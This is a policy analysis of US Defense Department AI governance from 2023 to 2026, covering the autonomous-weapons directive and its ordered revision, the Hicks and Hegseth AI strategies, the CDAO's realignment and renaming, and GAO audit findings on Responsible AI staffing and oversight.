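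There is little public record of how the directive's senior review has been used. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon was known to have gone through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review "with regard to any particular weapon system". No later official statement seems to name a weapon that passed, failed or received a waiver. Every weapon so far may have fitted an exemption, or officials may have approved some in secret. The public evidence is consistent with either.

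### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directed security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum required the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

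Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in countries that host them, and that those countries might then withdraw access to their bases. He added that an enemy could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the department had fielded in haste. He gave Hegseth until 26 June to answer six questions. Horowitz was less worried about the revision and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first, but he still wanted Congress to legislate the human role in decisions about force.

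The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June. Liang reported that the draft would write the senior review into law and make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, step in and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the department's operational testing office to check the weapons, and the Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

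Analysts disagreed about how much of the directive's vocabulary needed to change. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, while the choice of target is moving into the software that directs many drones at once. They would extend the definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without a human operator, whether it is in a munition or a command system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) argued that people were using the existing terms to mean different things and that the definitions should be tightened without a wholesale rewrite.

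The case for a modest change looks stronger where the software gives orders directly to armed drones. The department's definition depends on what a system does, so officials could already treat the software and drones together as one autonomous weapon, and a sentence in the new text could make that clear. Where the software only recommends targets and an officer accepts them, even the CSIS definition would exclude it, because a human still intervenes. An officer who accepts hundreds of recommendations an hour may exercise very little judgment, and changing the definition of "autonomous" would not address that problem.

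Whatever text emerges will also apply to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department aims to have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. However, a new command of this kind needs legislation.

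## Progress from 2023 to 2026 under two AI strategies

On 2 November 2023, twelve days before the toolkit came out, Hicks published a strategy for all of the department's AI work. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced a 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. It has six goals: better data, useful tools for offices and combat units, stronger governance with fewer policy barriers, shared computing infrastructure, partnerships with industry, universities and allies, and more staff with digital skills.

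The 2023 strategy presents the department's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the base, analytics in the middle and Responsible AI at the top. It defines Responsible AI much as the Pathway does, but adds "while delivering better, faster insights and improved mission outcomes". It addresses line 1.3.1 of the Pathway, which concerned the department's AI strategy, by referring readers to the Pathway for details and committing component leaders to the Pathway's objectives and the five principles.

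The strategy clearly commits to Responsible AI but adds little to what the Pathway already required, because it sets no new Responsible AI tasks. Responsible AI is the last of six priorities under governance, which also include cybersecurity and records management, and is not one of the strategy's six goals. Components had 60 days to name an office to carry out the strategy, and could then adapt the work to their own assessment of the quality of their data.

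Speed was already a large part of Hicks's strategy, which called for deploying software in hours or days instead of months or years, and for managing risk through constant release and feedback, "not by flawless forecasting". The reasoning was that a system becomes safer, more ethical and more useful if developers, users and testers keep correcting it together. Because testers were part of this cycle, faster deployment did not have to mean less testing.

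### The implementation plan and its two auditors

In the strategy, the DoD promised further guidance on how to carry it out and measure progress. A DoD Inspector General evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's (CDAO) artificial intelligence governance, published on 14 November 2024, found that this implementation plan was overdue and had still been a draft in June. CDAO officials attributed the delay to the strategy itself, which had taken longer than they expected.

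When GAO followed up on seven recommendations from 2022, it accepted implementation guidance that the CDAO had shared in March 2024. Partly because of that guidance, GAO closed the recommendations on reviewing the strategy and on performance indicators.

The two auditors were very probably looking at the same document. Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, told the Inspector General that the office had emailed the guidance to data leaders on 12 March 2023. He presumably meant 2024, because the strategy came out almost eight months after the date he gave. Turner argued that the guidance needed no signature of its own because the strategy had one. A working group had been following the guidance since March 2024, and representatives of 44 organizations attended its meetings that March and May. The Inspector General wanted an approved plan, which the CDAO had not provided by June, and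 counted the document as a draft. It closed the recommendation after the CDAO supplied a final version.

Neither auditor's decision shows that the strategy was working. The guidance set out a process for choosing measures of progress, but the working group still had to produce the measures and report to the CDAO Council, a body of senior leaders, at the end of September 2024.

The DoD Inspector General also found confusion about who was responsible for what. More than 60 official documents still assigned responsibilities to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO, and the draft policies would cancel or absorb only six of them. The CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them should provide it. The CDAO's charter, dated four days after the evaluation, cleared up some of this confusion, but no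 companion document defining the components' roles followed.

### The move under the research office

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's use of AI and carry out the White House's AI Action Plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Feinberg's memo listed other aims, including closer links between research and operations and clearer long-term funding for the main AI platforms.

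The Congressional Research Service called the change "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the JAIC's first director, said that moving an office away from the top leadership signals to the force that it "isn't a priority". Supporters answered that the research office and the CDAO could together take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. The Defense Innovation Unit had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress later ordered the unit to report directly to the secretary.

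Shanahan's warning fits what happened to Responsible AI better than what happened to AI in general. Five months later, the secretary gave the CDAO new powers and a long list of urgent projects. But CDAO officials told GAO that the RAI Division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the office restructured after the move.

The move also reopened the question of roles, because Feinberg's order required the research office to update the CDAO's charter, which was only nine months old. GAO reported that in August 2026 officials were still working on the update and on the companion document, and expected to finish by April 2027. If they meet that date, the department will have taken about five years to produce the guidance on these roles that GAO asked for in March 2022.

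### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

Hegseth issued three memos on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026, including a new AI strategy, and gave a speech about the agenda on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) calls for the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force in all its components. Hegseth wanted staff to redesign tasks as if today's AI had existed when the department first devised them, rather than just add AI to existing work.

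Seven "pace-setting projects" lead the effort. One, GenAI.mil, is meant to give commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Each project has a single leader and must show its progress to senior officials every month. Its future users were to give those officials a first demonstration within six months. By May the CDAO had invited companies to submit proposals for another of the projects, Swarm Forge, which tries out new ways of fighting with AI, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

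Hegseth also changed the ordinary rules for buying and approving AI. The CDAO must arrange with vendors to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". The Pathway is a policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive its requirements. The board may also be able to waive much of Directive 3000.09, although that directive has its own waiver procedure.

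The section on Responsible AI has the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It contains four instructions:

- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth links this to his rejection of diversity, equity and inclusion programs.
- It must use models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
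- Within 90 days, by 9 April, the CDAO must set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, as a primary criterion for buying it. Within 180 days, by 8 July, the acquisition office must put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

Usage policies are the terms AI companies set for their customers. Suppose a company forbids customers to use its model to choose targets, and an Army unit wants to use it that way. If that use is legal, the ban would stop the Army under the old terms but not under a contract with the new language, though the company could still refuse to sell.

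This idea of responsibility differs from the Pathway's. The five principles mostly limit what the department does, while the 2026 section mostly limits what vendors may build into their models and contracts. The memo neither mentions nor cancels the principles or the Pathway. GAO described the section as a clarification of Responsible AI and continued to treat the Pathway's division of work as current. An official could follow both by buying a model without vendor restrictions and then testing it against the principles. But without the vendor's limits, the department depends more on its own checks, so the condition of the office responsible for them matters more.

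### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth argues that companies improve their AI models so quickly that a force using one even a few months old is behind, and that rivals are in the same race. He expects small teams that put software into operators' hands and correct it within days to learn faster than committees that try to foresee every problem. He concludes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what people intend. In his January speech, he called it "unacceptable" that the department worked on cycles of months and years, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

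Delay does have drawbacks. An analyst who gets a useful tool in December instead of March works without it for nine months, and an adversary may not wait. Early use also exposes faults that laboratory testing misses, as Hicks had recognized in her strategy.

The argument is weakest where mistakes are serious or hard to notice. A user who gets a poor memo from a model can correct it and report the fault the same day. But if a model misidentifies a vehicle and someone fires on it, feedback comes too late for the people inside, and the error may go unreported. Hegseth's comparison covers both cases, but his memo does not estimate either risk or identify which uses need more care. The 30-day target makes the problem worse because a new model version can behave differently from the one a team has tested, and the team may have less than a month to find out how.

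The choice of measures also favors speed. Hegseth told the CDAO to track projects' deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions. Programs that do well on usage and mission effect can expect more money. In a speech about the CDAO's new team, he said the speed measures would become benchmarks for programs across the department, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A serious failure might reduce the score for mission effect, but the memo does not require a separate count of errors or near misses.

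The Pathway was based on the claim that testing creates trust and that trust speeds adoption. Hegseth's memo treats testing as one possible obstacle to adoption. Either view could be right about a particular program, and the department would need data on both delays and failures to tell which.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO published its audit of Responsible AI on 14 October 2026, after two years of work. A Senate committee had asked for the audit in its report on the annual defense bill.

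CDAO records showed that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), a news report on the audit. On that count, the department had completed 35, or 55%, in nearly four years. However, it was still far from having the fully staffed RAI office that the first line of effort called for. According to Bot Mutiny, a 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist. The division had filled three of them by February 2026.

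Three people could hardly do all of the division's work under the Pathway. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that this was "a very small number of folks" for a department-wide responsibility. Officials from the components also told GAO that more access to experts on Responsible AI would help them apply it.

CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the RAI Working Council also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They attributed the gap to competing work, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. The toolkit can explain only the beginning of the gap, since the CDAO released it in December 2024.

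Officials in four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work on the Pathway. Air Force officials were building their own oversight structure and found it hard to learn what other components were doing, according to Bot Mutiny. The council has met again since August 2025, but it still lacks the charter that the Pathway called for, which would set out who does what and how often the council meets. GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

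### The survey of ten projects

GAO also examined individual projects by surveying ten components: the five military services in the department, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI use case, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

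| Subject | Answers about the ten cases |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet; nine had set up oversight bodies in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
| Risks in operation | Six had identified risks; four had not |
| Requirements | Four said that none were aligned with the Responsible AI tenets |
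| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected continuous monitoring of outputs; three did not know |

The answers on risk are easy to misread because a team that has identified risks may have a more dangerous system or may have looked harder. The four teams that had found none may be working on something harmless, be at an early stage, or not have looked for any.

The answers on requirements are more worrying, because a developer builds and tests a system against its requirements. If nobody writes down that a target-recognition model must work in snow, the contractor has no duty to make it do so. Still, the tenets are broad priorities such as workforce and governance, so an official could answer "none" about a system that had strict accuracy targets. The four answers show only that the officials did not recognize the tenets in those requirements.

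On monitoring, Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, so a respondent might not know yet. But Hicks had called for real-time monitoring in her 2021 memo, four years before the survey, and monitoring is easier to provide for during design than after delivery. None of these teams had broken a binding rule by falling short of the tenets. Czyz said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", and described the tenets as something the department had signaled that its people should carry out.

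The sample of ten covers less than 3% of the 378 use cases the department reported, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. GAO cautioned that the sample cannot show how common these answers would be across the department.

The survey is also older than the audit's date suggests. It ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes, so it closed on the day Feinberg moved the CDAO and almost five months before Hegseth issued his strategy. GAO updated its summaries of the cases through March 2026, but the survey answers can't be used to judge the effect of either change. The weak points found in those answers already existed under the 2023 strategy, which had committed the department to the Pathway.

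### The recommendations and a new name

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the Working Council a charter and address the RAI Division's need for staff. The department agreed with both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October 2026. The department did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

The department agreed with all seven of GAO's 2022 recommendations on AI, and GAO has since closed six as implemented. The seventh, on defining roles for collaboration, is still open and closely resembles the new recommendation about the council. The department has also been slow to define and identify its AI workforce. It only partly agreed with an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for this work, and said it would need more money to carry out the recommendation fully. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. It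 has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's earlier recommendations about collaboration and the workforce.

On 13 November 2026, a month after the audit, the department announced that the CDAO, the office responsible for the charter, had become the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the change followed President Trump's direction to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use. Some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The department said that existing programs would continue uninterrupted, and it moved the office's public material to a new website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization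 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts soon urged the office to publish more about its work, as the CDAO had done.
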